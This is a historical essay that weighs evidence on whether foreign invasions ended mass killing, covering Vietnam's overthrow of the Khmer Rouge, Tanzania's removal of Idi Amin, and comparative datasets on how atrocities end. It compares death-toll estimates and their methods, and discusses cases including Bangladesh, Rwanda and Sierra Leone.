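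Ten days before the main attack, CIA analysts wrote that the Vietnamese could reach Phnom Penh "in a matter of days, if not hours", but they doubted that Hanoi would try. They expected it to fight for the land east of the Mekong, hope that the regime would collapse, and avoid a potentially long occupation fighting guerrillas. Vietnamese records later showed that Hanoi's commanders had planned from the start to take the whole country.

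The Khmer Rouge made Vietnam's conquest easier. They put much of their army near the border, where it fought the Vietnamese in set-piece battles, the kind it was least able to win. One of their divisions had already suffered heavy losses in such a battle at Snuol in mid-November. In the East, they had killed the officials and soldiers who knew the area, and the survivors there had strong reason to welcome an invader. Once the army's command broke down, its units scattered towards Thailand.

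The killing stopped across most of Cambodia when the regime fell. Within about three weeks Vietnam controlled the towns, ports and main roads, and the Khmer Rouge could no longer run their prisons or work camps there. They took some civilians with them and continued to rule them near the Thai border, so the change was slightly less abrupt than the date of 7 January suggests. The UN-backed tribunal that tried the surviving leaders found that a systematic attack on civilians lasted until at least 6 January 1979 (ECCC, *Summary of Judgement Case 002/02*, 2018). The case covered no later events, so the finding does not establish when the killing stopped, but it does show that the killing had not died out before the Vietnamese arrived.

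### How many people died, and how

Estimates of the death toll run from 741,000 to 3.3 million, though most careful ones fall between one million and a little over two million. The estimates differ because they use different evidence, and some cover different years.

| Estimate | Main evidence | All deaths due to the regime | Violent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese-backed government, early 1980s | Household reports and mass graves | 3.31 million | – |
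| Banister and Johnson, 1993 | Official count of 1980 | 1.05 million | – |
| Heuveline, 1998 (covers 1970–79) | Electoral rolls of 1992 | 2.52 million | 1.4 million |
| Documentation Center of Cambodia, 1999 | Mass graves | – | 1.1 million |
| Kiernan, 2003 | Interviews and population counts | 1.67–1.87 million | – |
| Tribunal's experts, 2010 | Review of earlier studies | 1.75–2.2 million | 0.8–1.3 million |
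| Heuveline, 2015 | Censuses of 1962 and 1998 | 1.9 million (1.2–2.8 million) | 1.09 million (0.73–1.46 million) |

The government's figure is the least reliable. Its staff asked households across the country about their dead but did not correct for relatives in different places reporting the same death. They also added bodies from mass graves to the reported deaths.

Kiernan used about 500 family interviews, most of them with refugees on the Thai border and the rest in France. He calculated death rates for different ethnic and geographic groups and applied each rate to the size of the group, which gave a total of 1.671 million deaths. He puts the loss at about 19 percent of the ethnic Khmer majority and 36 percent of the Muslim Cham. Kiernan (2003) explains in *The Demography of Genocide in Southeast Asia* that population counts from before and after the regime point to a similar or slightly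 higher total. However, refugees are not a random sample, and the interviews could not include families with no survivors.

The demographer Patrick Heuveline avoids that problem by treating deaths as whatever is left over when everything else in the population has been accounted for:

excess deaths = population in 1975 − population in 1979 + births − deaths expected in normal times + net immigration

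Nobody counted Cambodia's population in 1975 or 1979, so Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, projected the 1962 census forward to April 1975 and the 1998 census back to January 1979. The projections depended on 47 uncertain quantities, such as birth rates during the civil war. He gave each a range of plausible values, drew from those ranges at random, and repeated the calculation 10,000 times. The median result was 1.9 million excess deaths, or 21 percent of the people at risk. He estimated a 95 percent chance that the true figure was between 1.2 and 2.8 million and less than a 1 percent chance that it exceeded three million, which makes the government's total very unlikely.

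Much of the disagreement between the other estimates comes from their different figures for the 1975 population. Judith Banister and Paige Johnson started from 7.3 million people and found 1.05 million excess deaths, a figure *Khmer Rouge Victim Numbers, Estimating* also gives. Kiernan started from almost 7.9 million. Heuveline's range for that year is 7.62 to 8.75 million, so 7.3 million looks too low.

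His earlier figure of 2.52 million covers the whole decade from 1970, so it includes deaths in the civil war that brought the Khmer Rouge to power. The later figure counts only deaths between 17 April 1975 and 7 January 1979.

#### Executions, hunger and disease

Researchers agree less about how people died. Hunger and disease kill mainly the very young and the old, and they kill both sexes, so an unusual number of deaths among adult men suggests violence. Heuveline used this difference to estimate that about 1.09 million people died violently, more than 80 percent of them male. To be cautious, he assumed that hunger and disease had killed as many people as was consistent with the pattern of women's deaths, so the violent total may be too low.

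By 1999 the Documentation Center of Cambodia had mapped about 20,000 burial pits, which it believed held 1.1 million victims of execution, almost the same as Heuveline's number. Kiernan objects that nobody had exhumed all the pits, counted the bodies or established how each person died. In Pursat province, for example, people dug graves in 1976 and 1977 for victims of hunger and disease. He is right about the method, and the match may be a coincidence.

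An older estimate by the historian Milton Osborne attributed 31 percent of the deaths to execution, which would be about 520,000 of Kiernan's 1.671 million and less than half of Heuveline's figure. Cambodia Tribunal Monitor's *KRT Releases Demographic Survey Results* (2010) describes a report by the tribunal's experts, Ewa Tabeau and They Kheam, that put violent deaths at between 800,000 and 1.3 million. The demographic evidence now favours the higher numbers, but some 800,000 people probably still died of hunger, overwork and disease. Stopping the executions would not have saved them, because their deaths came from how the regime fed people and made them work.

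### Whether the border war made the killing worse

Kiernan, quoted by Tufts University, writes that the "most horrific slaughter" came in the regime's last six months, in the areas bordering Vietnam. The numbers support him on massacres. If the 1.9 million deaths had been spread evenly over time and across the country, the Eastern Zone would have lost about 9,000 people a month from all causes. In the second half of 1978, it lost roughly 14,000 to 40,000 a month to the purge alone.

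Cambodians may have been dying at least as fast in 1976, when the border was mostly quiet, as in late 1978. The regime's own population figures fell by 400,000 between March and August 1976. Those counts may be poor, but they suggest that the country was losing people very fast.

The war with Vietnam almost certainly made the purge of the East worse. The Centre justified the purge by accusing people of sympathy with Vietnam, and began it the same spring that Hanoi gave up on the regime. Ethnic Vietnamese civilians suffered earlier. In the ECCC's *Treatment of the Vietnamese*, the investigating judges describe mass killings of them in two eastern provinces from 1977 onwards.

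The Khmer Rouge did not need a war to start purging. The Centre's campaign against the eastern leadership was under way in 1976, before the big raids, and the party's hunt for Vietnamese influence had begun even earlier. Khmer Rouge attacks were also the main cause of the war. If peace had somehow held, there might have been no massacre in the East on the scale of 1978, so compared with that outcome, the invasion prevented fewer deaths. But Cambodians would still have been living under the system that had already killed huge numbers of them.

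### What would have happened without the invasion

The SSRC essay makes the best case for doubting that the killing would have continued. It describes the massacres as waves that the party started by order and could stop the same way. By December 1978 the purge of the East may have been nearly over anyway, since the Centre had already killed most of the zone's leaders and a great many of its civilians.

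A pause after one purge would not have protected the next group. Tufts describes the regime's criteria for being unfit as "ever-widening", and each purge gave the leadership new suspects among the victims' relatives and colleagues. An order to stop the executions would not have ended the deaths from hunger either. The tribunal found that people died of malnutrition, overwork and a lack of medical care in the cooperatives and on the large irrigation projects, where supervisors threatened to cut the rations of anyone who failed to do their assigned work. To stop those deaths, the party would have had to abandon forced labour, which it saw as its main instrument of class struggle.

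Exhaustion might have forced the Khmer Rouge to stop killing, since Pol Pot needed rice and was running out of healthy workers. But this shortage had done little to restrain the party before. In December 1976 an internal report called the labour force "feeble" everywhere except in the East. Less than two years later, the party Centre killed at least 100,000 people in that zone. Mass hunger could also have brought the state down, but starving people are rarely able to overthrow a government, and many people would have died during a slow collapse.

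The other way the killings might have ended was a coup or revolt. The SSRC essay understates the eastern mutiny when it says there was "no domestic opposition to speak of". Those rebels had soldiers, territory and a friendly border, but they still lost most of their leaders in a week. Officials elsewhere had even less chance. Khek Penn, an official in the northwest, told villagers that Cambodia wanted only to defend its own land and live in peace. The party arrested him, and his replacements talked of conquest.

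The CIA's analysts would not rule out a sudden change in Phnom Penh, such as the return of Norodom Sihanouk, the country's former ruler, or a descent into anarchy. But they admitted to a "basic ignorance" of the regime's internal politics, so this reflected their uncertainty more than a forecast. Pol Pot's death would not have helped for many years, since he lived until 1998.

Vietnam could instead have built up a Cambodian rebel army and supported it with limited forces of its own. CIA analysts thought this could take years. The Khmer Rouge had just killed at least 100,000 people on suspicion of sympathy with Vietnam, and a long insurgency would have led them to suspect many more.

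Nobody knows how many more people would have died without the invasion. By Heuveline's middle estimate, the regime caused about 510,000 excess deaths a year. Another half a million people would have died in two more years at half that rate, or in ten more years at a tenth of it. More than six million people were still alive under the regime's control. The invasion very likely prevented hundreds of thousands of deaths, and it may have prevented more than a million.

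### Vietnam's motives and the reaction abroad

Vietnam invaded to end the Khmer Rouge's raids, which were killing people and draining money from reconstruction, and to replace an ally of China with a government it could control, not to rescue Cambodians. It had kept quiet about the Khmer Rouge for years. One refugee from a border village recalled that Vietnamese officials still called the Khmer Rouge friends after they had shelled the village and killed hundreds of people, and that loudspeaker broadcasts about what the "friends" had done began only in early 1978. In *The Myth of Humanitarian Intervention*, the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller concludes that Vietnam acted from self-defence and imperial ambition, but accepts that the results for Cambodians were good on balance.

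The magazine MERIP lists Vietnam among the governments that justified an invasion on humanitarian grounds, whereas Heller says that Vietnam claimed self-defence. Heller's account fits better with what Hanoi was saying at the time. In December 1978 it denied having any troops in Cambodia and attributed the fighting to Cambodian insurgents, which would have been an odd way to prepare a humanitarian defence. Self-defence was a reasonable justification for responding to the raids, but a much weaker one for replacing the government and occupying the country for a decade.

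Other states would probably have rejected either argument. Western governments condemned the invasion, and the Khmer Rouge kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations even though a rival government ran most of the country. Lee and Ducci (2020), in *No humanitarian intervention in Asian genocides*, quote Kiernan's observation that no Western country ever voted against the Khmer Rouge's right to represent their former victims. They argue that Washington tolerated the Khmer Rouge's crimes because the group was fighting Vietnam, the main US enemy in the region. Member states also had a principled reason not to recognise a government that a foreign army had installed, since doing so might encourage other invasions. But they could have upheld that principle by leaving the seat empty.

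On 17 February 1979, China attacked northern Vietnam with 200,000 troops and 400 tanks, while most of Vietnam's field army was in Cambodia and only about 70,000 regular soldiers and border guards remained at home, according to HistoryNet. China withdrew a month later. The attack was not only a response to the fall of Phnom Penh. *Deng Xiaoping's Long War* (Zhang, 2015) shows that Chinese troops were ordered to deploy to the border on 9 December 1978, more than two weeks before the main Vietnamese invasion. *Deng Xiaoping and China's Decision to go to War with Vietnam* (Zhang, 2010) attributes the decision to China's worsening relations with Hanoi, Vietnam's new alliance with the Soviet Union, and Deng's wish to improve China's position in the world while he pursued economic reform.

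None of this restored the Khmer Rouge. Vietnam kept its army in Cambodia through the Chinese attack and for ten years after it.

### Famine and civil war after 1979

People kept dying after the regime fell, as famine struck parts of Cambodia later in 1979. The Khmer Rouge bear most of the responsibility because they had wrecked farming and left people too weak to survive a bad season, but an invasion during the rice harvest must have made the famine worse. Heuveline's estimate of 1.9 million deaths excludes these later deaths because it stops at 7 January.

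The famine was nonetheless far less deadly than Khmer Rouge rule. Heuveline estimates that the population was between 6.1 and 6.64 million at the start of 1979. The new government counted 6.59 million at the end of 1980, although many refugees had left by then. Another two years of deaths at the earlier rate would have reduced the population by about a million, before counting births, and there is no sign of such a loss.

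The civil war lasted much longer. Thousands of Khmer Rouge soldiers had reached the Thai border, where they could rest and rearm out of reach of Vietnam's army. China, the United States and most Western countries backed them in one way or another, and international aid reached them in the refugee camps. In 1982 the Khmer Rouge formed a coalition with two non-communist groups. Vietnam attacked the rebels' border bases every dry season, and Facts on File's *Vietnam Begins Cambodia Offensive* (1984) reported that an offensive in April 1984 was still aimed at all three groups. In December 1978 the CIA had warned of an indefinite occupation in support of a government surrounded by guerrillas, possibly with Chinese help. A peace agreement came only in 1991, and the United Nations supervised elections in 1993.

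The third test is whether mass killing resumed, and in Cambodia it did not. Civilians kept dying in the fighting, and the new government was not democratic, but nobody again killed Cambodians on anything like the scale of the 1970s. The Vietnamese occupation, which many governments condemned, was probably essential to this. In December 1978, CIA analysts thought Hanoi's Cambodian allies were far too weak to hold the country by themselves. If Vietnam had withdrawn in the spring of 1979, as its critics demanded, the Khmer Rouge would have had an army on the border, a powerful patron and very little to stop them. By the time the Vietnamese left in 1989, the government they had installed had its own army, and the Khmer Rouge never retook Phnom Penh.

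## Why Idi Amin's defeat did not end mass killing in Uganda

Tanzanian troops and Ugandan exiles took Kampala from Idi Amin in April 1979, three months after Vietnam's army reached Phnom Penh. Vietnam kept its troops in Cambodia for ten years, and nobody there killed on the Khmer Rouge's scale again. Tanzania soon handed over security to a new Ugandan army, which was massacring civilians within two years. By 1985 that army may have killed more people than Amin's forces had.

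### How Amin's forces killed

The purge of Acholi and Langi soldiers began with the killing of several hundred officers between January and May 1971 and peaked between May and July. Tufts University lists about 800 killed or missing at Jinja barracks, 150 to 250 killed at Mbarara, 120 at Moroto and 50 at the Magamaga depot. Those massacres account for about a fifth of the 5,000 to 6,000 deaths usually attributed to the purge, so either most victims died elsewhere or the total is too high.

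Few foreigners believed the early reports of mass killing. Diplomats tended to assume that Amin was suppressing the remaining resistance to his coup. The Daily Monitor's *How many people did Amin really kill?* cites the historian Phares Mutibwa, who says that the British and Israelis in Kampala openly ridiculed such talk. Two Americans, the journalist Nicholas Stroh and the sociologist Robert Siedle, disappeared in July 1971 after asking about a reported mutiny.

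Barracks massacres recurred in 1972, 1973 and 1977, but the purges eased as Amin recruited new men. The army grew from 10,000 to 25,000 soldiers, most of them foreigners.

The killing of civilians was less organised. Agents arrested Wycliffe Kato, the director of civil aviation, as he was boarding a plane. In a memoir quoted by the Wilson Center, he wrote that the State Research Bureau, one of Amin's new security agencies, sent a team to kill anyone an informer reported, without investigating. A 1975 decree extended the death penalty to hoarding, smuggling and profiteering. In *Beyond Idi Amin*, Lowman (2020) attributes the violence to a weak state whose rulers could not control their own agencies. Soldiers used their powers to rob people, and civilians denounced one another out of malice.

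Late in Amin's rule, the army purged its ranks again, and more civilians died as rebel movements grew stronger. In 1978 Tanzanian soldiers found 120 dead Ugandan soldiers near the border. Tanzania's government said Ugandans had executed the men and dumped the bodies, but nobody has established how they died.

### Where the death tolls come from

The usual range of 100,000 to 500,000 deaths comes from a committee of the New York City Bar Association, and later writers took it from a 1999 Human Rights Watch report. The older figures behind it are not much more reliable. In 1977, the International Commission of Jurists relayed two former ministers' minimum of 80,000 to 90,000 deaths but warned that no reliable estimate was yet possible. Amnesty International gave a US Senate subcommittee its figure of 300,000 deaths in June 1978.

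Some of these numbers changed as other sources repeated them. The Daily Monitor attributes to the jurists a range of 80,000 to 300,000 for Amin's whole eight-year rule, but their minimum covered only two years. It also attributes an estimate of 500,000 to Amnesty together with exile groups. *Notes on the Civil and Political Strife in Uganda* gives an upper limit of 100,000, which is the lower limit of most other ranges.

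None of these totals comes from counting deaths, and a demographic estimate like Heuveline's for Cambodia might not resolve the uncertainty. His 95 percent range spanned 1.6 million deaths, over three times the highest figure for Uganda, and the two countries had populations of roughly similar size.

Written records reveal little about the killing. In 1974 Amin set up an inquiry into disappearances, which detailed 221 cases, only a minimum, and held his own security forces responsible for most of them. According to Epstein's *Uganda's Two Tyrants* (2026), the historian Derek Peterson, who spent years rescuing Ugandan government archives, found almost no trace of the killing in them. Reporters who entered the State Research Bureau's headquarters after Amin fell saw bodies and files on people's loyalty, but the files have since vanished. A later commission investigated the political violence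 of 1962 to 1986, but Peterson says in Geeska's *Derek Peterson* (2025) that it had very little money and that almost everyone ignored its report.

Some scholars now think the accepted figures are much too high. Mahmood Mamdani, a Ugandan political scientist whose family Amin expelled with the country's other Asians in 1972, argues in *Slow Poison* (2025) that accusations of mass murder were vastly exaggerated and that most atrocities targeted real or suspected enemies within the military. *Mamdani’s bombshell book explodes Yoweri Museveni, Idi Amin myths*, a review by the Kenyan journalist Salim Lone, gives the example of a British newspaper's report that soldiers had raped and massacred women students at Makerere University. Mazrui looked into the report and was satisfied that neither had happened. Mazrui (1980), *Amin var en tyran, men blev hans terror overdrevet?*, had already argued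 that the press exaggerated Amin's terror. Lone admits that his magazine published accounts of atrocities in 1979 that he now doubts.

If most of the dead were soldiers, the total must be well below 300,000, because the army never had more than about 25,000 men at once. But disproving particular stories does not produce a new total, and Lone's review gives none. Peterson's book does not help either, since Adima, in *Book Review*, notes that Peterson readily admits it adds no new knowledge of the terror. Daly (2026), in *Big Men and Little People*, stresses that neither historian denies Amin's violence, though he finds that *Slow Poison* sometimes reads like an apologia. Tens of thousands of deaths seem close to certain. A total of 300,000 is possible, but there is very little evidence for it.

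### The war with Tanzania

Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, had been Amin's enemy since the coup. He sheltered Obote, insisted that Obote was still Uganda's lawful president, and asked a rally in Dar es Salaam how he could sit at the same table as a killer. Amin wanted advanced jets to attack Tanzania. Epstein writes that when Israel and Britain refused to sell them, Amin turned to Muammar Qaddafi's Libya.

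In late 1978 Ugandan forces pursued dissidents into Tanzania and seized part of the Kagera region, west of Lake Victoria. Tanzania took a few months to push the Ugandan forces out. Stopping at the border would have left Tanzania facing a neighbour who had for years been looking for the means to attack it, so Nyerere sent the army on into Uganda alongside Ugandan exiles, and the aim became Amin's removal.

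Britain backed the advance and, according to Lone, supplied arms to Obote's militias through Tanzania. Its foreign secretary, David Owen, had compared Amin to Pol Pot and considered having him assassinated. Libya sent troops to fight for Amin, but they could not save him. Many of Amin's own soldiers were reportedly drunk. He had also killed many of his experienced officers, and the foreigners who replaced them had less reason to die for Uganda. Kampala fell on 11 April 1979, and Amin fled to Libya and later to Saudi Arabia.

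The war was a heavy burden for a country as poor as Tanzania. Mamdani accuses Nyerere of impoverishing the country by spending vast sums he did not have on preparing to topple Amin.

Amin's forces would probably have gone on killing if Tanzania had stopped at the border. The historian A.B.K. Kasozi compared the violence under Amin to a tide that rose whenever the regime was in crisis or someone tried to remove him. The surge of 1978 therefore might not have lasted, but others would probably have followed. Amin lived until 2003, but he had a weaker grip on power than Hitler or Pol Pot and had already survived several plots and assassination attempts. Ugandan officers overthrew Obote in 1971 and again in 1985, and might well have overthrown Amin within a few years.

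### Reprisals in West Nile

Revenge killings began before the war was over. Soon after Tanzanian troops reached the northern town of Gulu, young Acholi men massacred more than a hundred people from ethnic groups of the West Nile region, Amin's homeland.

Uganda's new army, the Uganda National Liberation Army, drew mainly on Acholi and Langi soldiers, whose relatives Amin's men had murdered. Sabiiti Mutengesa recounts in SSRC's *From Pearl to Pariah* that two of the army's commanders, Tito Okello and David Oyite-Ojok, asked the interim president, Yusuf Lule, for permission to "punish the people of West Nile for their misdeeds". Lule refused and told the Tanzanian commander to keep Acholi and Langi troops out of the region, which the Tanzanians did until 1980.

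When the UNLA took over in West Nile, it began to devastate the region. Amin's former soldiers raided from Zaire, and after each raid government troops massacred local people, sometimes by locking them in their huts and setting the huts on fire. In June 1981 soldiers attacked a Catholic mission at Ombachi where the Red Cross was sheltering thousands of displaced people, and killed scores of them. Country Studies' *The Second Obote Regime* records that the government expelled the Red Cross for reporting the massacre.

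The Minority Rights Group estimated that government forces killed up to 30,000 people in West Nile. About 500,000 people fled, some 80 percent of the region's population. Many more would probably have died if there had been no border nearby. Tanzanian forces had protected these people while stationed there, so the timing of the handover mattered a great deal.

### The 1980 election and the Luwero killings

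Uganda had three governments in the 20 months after Amin fell. Epstein writes that after Lule lost office in 1979, troops under Yoweri Museveni, a commander in the anti-Amin forces, massacred people who demonstrated in Lule's support. By the December 1980 election, a military commission ran the country, with Museveni as vice-chairman.

Obote's party officially won the election, but most historians regard the result as fraudulent. Even by the official count, the party won only 1 of the 34 seats in Buganda, the kingdom around Kampala whose monarchy Obote had abolished in the 1960s. It gained that seat two weeks later, when officials reversed the declared result. Museveni, whose own party had lost, began a guerrilla war and founded the National Resistance Army (NRA).

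The NRA based itself in the Luwero Triangle, north-west of the capital, where many people hated Obote and supported the rebels. In January 1983 the government launched Operation Bonanza, in which the UNLA destroyed villages, farms and small towns and killed or drove out hundreds of thousands of people. The UNLA still could not defeat the rebels, and it took further revenge on civilians. Soldiers also persecuted Rwandan immigrants and many Ugandans from the south-west, calling them all Banyarwanda. At least 80,000 of them lost their homes from September 1982.

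One study found that soldiers had killed up to 80 percent of the heads of households in the parish of Kasana, or about 640 people if Kasana had the Luwero average of 800 households per parish. The same rate across all 130 parishes would mean about 83,000 deaths among heads of households alone, but Kasana housed the army's tactical headquarters and was probably one of the worst-hit parishes.

Both sides had political reasons to shape the record. Mutengesa is openly hostile to Obote and relies partly on Museveni's autobiography. *A Macabre Exhibit* (2015) describes how Museveni's government has displayed human remains from Luwero when its legitimacy was in question. UPC Ideology School's *Notes on Concealment of Genocide in Uganda* (2024) republishes a paper in which the author, apparently Obote, complains that critics called him to account for Luwero while ignoring massacres by Museveni's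 army. But Obote's government did acknowledge in 1984 that its soldiers had killed people at an Anglican theological college in Namugongo, where the toll reached 87, according to a chronology in Kannyo.

National death tolls for Obote's second government are as doubtful as those for Amin's. Sutori, a site for classroom presentations, attributes a figure of more than 300,000 civilian deaths by July 1985 to Amnesty International, but the site is a poor source for such a claim.

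| Government and period | Who gave the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Amin, first two years | Two former ministers | At least 80,000–90,000 |
| Amin, to 1978 | Amnesty International | 300,000 |
| Amin, whole rule | New York City Bar Association | 100,000–500,000 |
| Amin, whole rule | Kasozi | Up to 300,000 |
| Obote, 1980–85, West Nile only | Minority Rights Group | Up to 30,000 |
| Obote, 1980–85 | Amnesty International, according to Sutori | More than 300,000 |
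| Obote, 1962–71 and 1980–85 | Kasozi | 50,000–1 million |

If both Amnesty figures were right, about 40,000 people a year died under Amin and about 65,000 a year under Obote's second government. Origins' *Idi Amin's Coup d'État, Uganda 1971* also describes Obote's second period as the more destructive. Kasozi described violence in those years as "always at high tide". A higher yearly toll under Obote is plausible, but the margins of error are far larger than the difference between the two estimates.

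### How Obote's second government fell

Obote's army split between Acholi and Langi before the rebels defeated it. Oyite-Ojok, the army's chief of staff, died in a helicopter crash in December 1983, and politicians and officers accused one another of arranging it. Obote took most of a year to choose a successor, then promoted a fellow Langi over the Acholi officer many soldiers had expected him to pick. Acholi troops were already complaining that they did the fighting while Langi got the promotions. In June 1985, a mainly Acholi unit near Jinja refused to go west to fight the NRA and exchanged fire with the Langi officers who had brought the order.

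Acholi officers overthrew Obote in July 1985 and made Tito Okello president. The coup did not stop the massacres. Soldiers looted and killed in Lango, Obote's home region. Okello also brought some of Amin's former fighters back into the army. He signed a power-sharing agreement with Museveni in Nairobi in December, but neither side carried it out. The NRA captured Kampala the following month and controlled the northern towns of Gulu and Kitgum by March 1986.

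A split in the army and then a rebel victory ended the killing under Obote and Okello. No foreign army was needed, though donors and Nyerere himself had grown weary of Obote's atrocities. But this took five years and did not end mass violence in Uganda. Remnants of the defeated army attacked in August 1986 and began a northern war that lasted about twenty years, in which both rebels and government forces committed atrocities.

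### Why removing Amin was not enough

Amin's defeat did not change how Ugandans fought over power. The British had recruited soldiers mainly from the north, and independent governments continued the practice. In 1969 the north had 19 percent of the population but supplied 61 percent of the army. A leader who took power with one group's soldiers had reason to fear soldiers from another. Amin's men killed Acholi and Langi. After his defeat, Acholi and Langi soldiers killed people from West Nile, and in 1985 Acholi soldiers turned on the Langi.

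If Mazrui and Lowman are right that much of the violence under Amin came from soldiers and informers acting for themselves, his departure could have ended only part of it. Someone still had to disarm or discipline the men with guns. The Allies did this in Germany by occupying it, and the Vietnamese occupation gave Cambodia time to build an army that could hold off the Khmer Rouge.

The quiet year in West Nile suggests that a longer Tanzanian occupation might have helped, but Tanzania could hardly afford one. Nyerere had also backed Obote from the start, so Tanzanian troops who stayed might have ended up fighting the rebels for Obote.

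### Two ways to classify Amin's fall

In their 2006 SSRC essay, de Waal and Conley-Zilkic did not include Amin's fall among the decisive foreign endings of mass killing, partly because the killing under Amin was not one of the nineteen episodes they surveyed. The only Ugandan episode on their list was Luwero.

Conley also worked on the later Tufts dataset, which codes Amin's case as an international defeat and Obote's second regime as a defeat by domestic rebels. The two accounts are closer than these labels suggest because, according to the Tufts page on Amin, his overthrow changed the patterns of violence against civilians but did not end the violence.

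It makes sense for a study of what stops a killing regime to follow one perpetrator, as Tufts does. Otherwise a victory would not count as an ending if someone else started killing a few years later. The essay mostly follows the country instead, which makes more sense for judging whether an invasion made people safer, since a farmer in Luwero in 1983 had gained very little from Amin's exile. The essay is less strict about Rwanda, where it credits the rebels with ending the genocide even though it says the aftermath spread violence across the region.

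Uganda supports the premise that foreign armies have stopped some killing regimes, and that premise requires only the narrower Tufts reading. But Uganda is weak evidence that many more people would die if foreign defeat were no longer possible. Amin's army might have removed him anyway, and nobody can show from the available figures that fewer Ugandans died in the six years after the invasion than would have died if he had stayed.

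## How often foreign force has ended mass killing

Invasions like those that toppled Pol Pot and Amin are rare. Conley and Hazlett attribute only four of the 43 endings in their dataset, about 9 percent, mainly to armed foreign intervention. The share depends on which atrocities one includes and what counts as foreign, but under any reasonable choice, foreign defeat is not the usual way mass killing ends.

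### What the surveys found

Almost all earlier research on how atrocities end had studied the effects of outside measures such as sanctions and peacekeeping. Conley and Hazlett instead examined every atrocity since 1945 that killed at least 50,000 civilians and asked what had stopped it. Their team wrote a case study of each, consulted outside experts on the difficult ones, and used the lowest credible estimate of the death toll.

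Of the 43 atrocities, 11 ended with the perpetrators' defeat. Nobody drove the killers from power in the other 32, of which 16 ended as planned and 16 through a strategic shift. Atrocities that ended as planned lasted 3.9 years on average, and all the others 7.3 years, according to the World Peace Foundation's *New Dataset and Typology*. Perpetrators who meet little resistance can finish quickly, so this difference does not show that fighting them prolongs the killing. A quick finish also leaves outsiders less time to intervene.

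Endings as planned have become less common in recent decades and strategic shifts more common, while the share of defeats has hardly changed. Conley's 2016 edited volume for the World Peace Foundation suggests that this is because a state could use overwhelming force against civilians during the Cold War and keep its standing abroad, but mediators, peacekeepers, human rights campaigns and stronger armed groups made that harder after 1990. It still found that national politics determined when killing stopped far more than foreign policy did.

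In *When states go bad*, Bellamy (2015) surveyed mass killings by states since 1945. He found that about half ended when the perpetrators decided to stop, usually because they had got what they wanted. He called foreign armed intervention "extremely rare" and thought advocates should stop treating it as the default remedy.

De Waal and Conley-Zilkic's 2006 SSRC essay gives foreign force a somewhat larger role. It lists nineteen episodes, going back to the killing of the Herero in 1904. Foreign armies decisively ended three of them: the Holocaust, Bangladesh and Cambodia. That is 16 percent, or 21 percent counting Kosovo, where NATO bombing made Serbia give way. But De Waal and Conley-Zilkic called the list incomplete and offered it as a challenge to other experts. Six of the nineteen episodes came from a single seminar, so the percentage partly reflects which cases interested the participants.

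### The four foreign endings

The Tufts case studies identify three of Conley and Hazlett's four cases as Bangladesh in 1971 and Cambodia and Uganda in 1979. The fourth is probably Sierra Leone. Conley and Hazlett note that only three of the four involved regime change, which is consistent with Sierra Leone being the fourth, because the main killers there were rebels and not the government.

The Revolutionary United Front (RUF) invaded Sierra Leone from Liberia in 1991. Its worst assault came in January 1999, when it attacked the capital, Freetown, together with mutinous soldiers. Tufts University's *Sierra Leone* cites a government pathologist who registered the burial of 7,335 people killed there. A Nigerian-led West African force took about three weeks to drive the attackers out. The government and the RUF signed a peace agreement in July, and the killing subsided. The much better-known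 British intervention began only in May 2000, after the RUF had taken some 300 UN peacekeepers hostage. It helped defeat the rebels and may well have prevented another round of killing, but it did not end the atrocities of the 1990s.

Sierra Leone barely qualifies for the dataset. The Tufts researchers put the death toll at 30,000 to 50,000, and only the top of that range meets their threshold. The human rights group Benetech and the American Bar Association statistically analyzed three separate surveys and found between 10,000 and 30,000 deaths. If that estimate is right, Sierra Leone should not be in the dataset.

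Domestic forces inflicted most of the other defeats, including those in Rwanda, Somalia and Uganda under Obote. In two cases, a foreign army's withdrawal did more to reduce the killing than any foreign intervention. At least 500,000 Afghans died during the Soviet occupation, and Tufts University records that atrocities there declined as foreign forces withdrew. The researchers code Vietnam between 1965 and 1975 the same way.

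Neutral peacekeepers did not bring about any of the 43 endings. Armies that took sides did not always succeed either, and some committed atrocities themselves, as Rwanda's did in Zaire.

### Cases on the boundary

#### India in East Pakistan, 1971

Until 1971 Pakistan consisted of two territories more than 1,000 miles apart, with India between them. The Awami League, which wanted autonomy for the eastern territory, won the 1970 election there by a wide margin. In March 1971 the army responded with an offensive against students, intellectuals, Hindus and anyone else it associated with Bengali independence. Millions fled to India, which trained and armed Bengali guerrillas. Pakistan bombed Indian airfields on 3 December, India launched a full invasion, and the Pakistani army in the east surrendered on 16 December.

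It is less certain that the massacres would have continued without India's intervention. According to the SSRC essay, few of Pakistan's rulers supported the killing, the army was reluctant to keep it up, and the pace had slowed as the conflict became a more regular war against guerrillas. But on 14 December, two days before the surrender, a militia allied with the army was still rounding up and killing writers, professors and doctors in Dhaka.

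The best evidence that the invasion saved lives concerns hunger and disease. Researchers at a cholera laboratory had been recording every birth and death among about 120,000 people in Matlab Bazar, a rural district. According to Tufts University's *Bangladesh*, the death rate there rose from 15 to 21 per thousand in the year of the war, and the monthly figures followed the course of the fighting. Extrapolating to the whole territory gave nearly 500,000 excess deaths. This method could miss large massacres elsewhere, and one district may not be representative, but the evidence for this estimate is far better than for the claims of up to three million dead. Food consumption had fallen close to starvation level, so a war that continued through 1972 would probably have killed many more people even if the army had stopped its massacres.

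India's victory did not end Bengali attacks on the Biharis, Muslims who had moved to what is now Bangladesh from northern India after 1947 and whom many Bengalis associated with Pakistan. One estimate puts the number of Biharis killed at 50,000. Bangladesh is still a clearer case than Uganda of foreign force ending mass killing, because the Pakistani army left for good and no one killed on that scale afterward.

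#### The Rwandan Patriotic Front, 1994

Rwandan soldiers, militias and some 200,000 civilians killed at least 500,000 Tutsi between April and July 1994. That was about 77 percent of the Tutsi in the country, which implies that about 150,000 survived. The Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF) went on the offensive as soon as the killing began, and the genocide ended when the RPF captured the capital, Kigali, in July.

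The RPF resembled a foreign army in some respects. Tutsi exiles founded it in Uganda in 1987, several of its leaders had fought for Museveni, and it invaded Rwanda from Uganda in 1990. But it did not belong to another state, and its members thought of themselves as Rwandans whom earlier governments had kept out of their country. According to Human Rights Watch, RPF instructors taught recruits that the movement was neither Hutu nor Tutsi and accepted anyone who shared its aims. Tufts University codes the ending as a defeat by domestic rebels, which seems correct, though the defeat depended heavily on a foreign refuge. The Tutsi inside Rwanda could never have built such an army with the government watching them.

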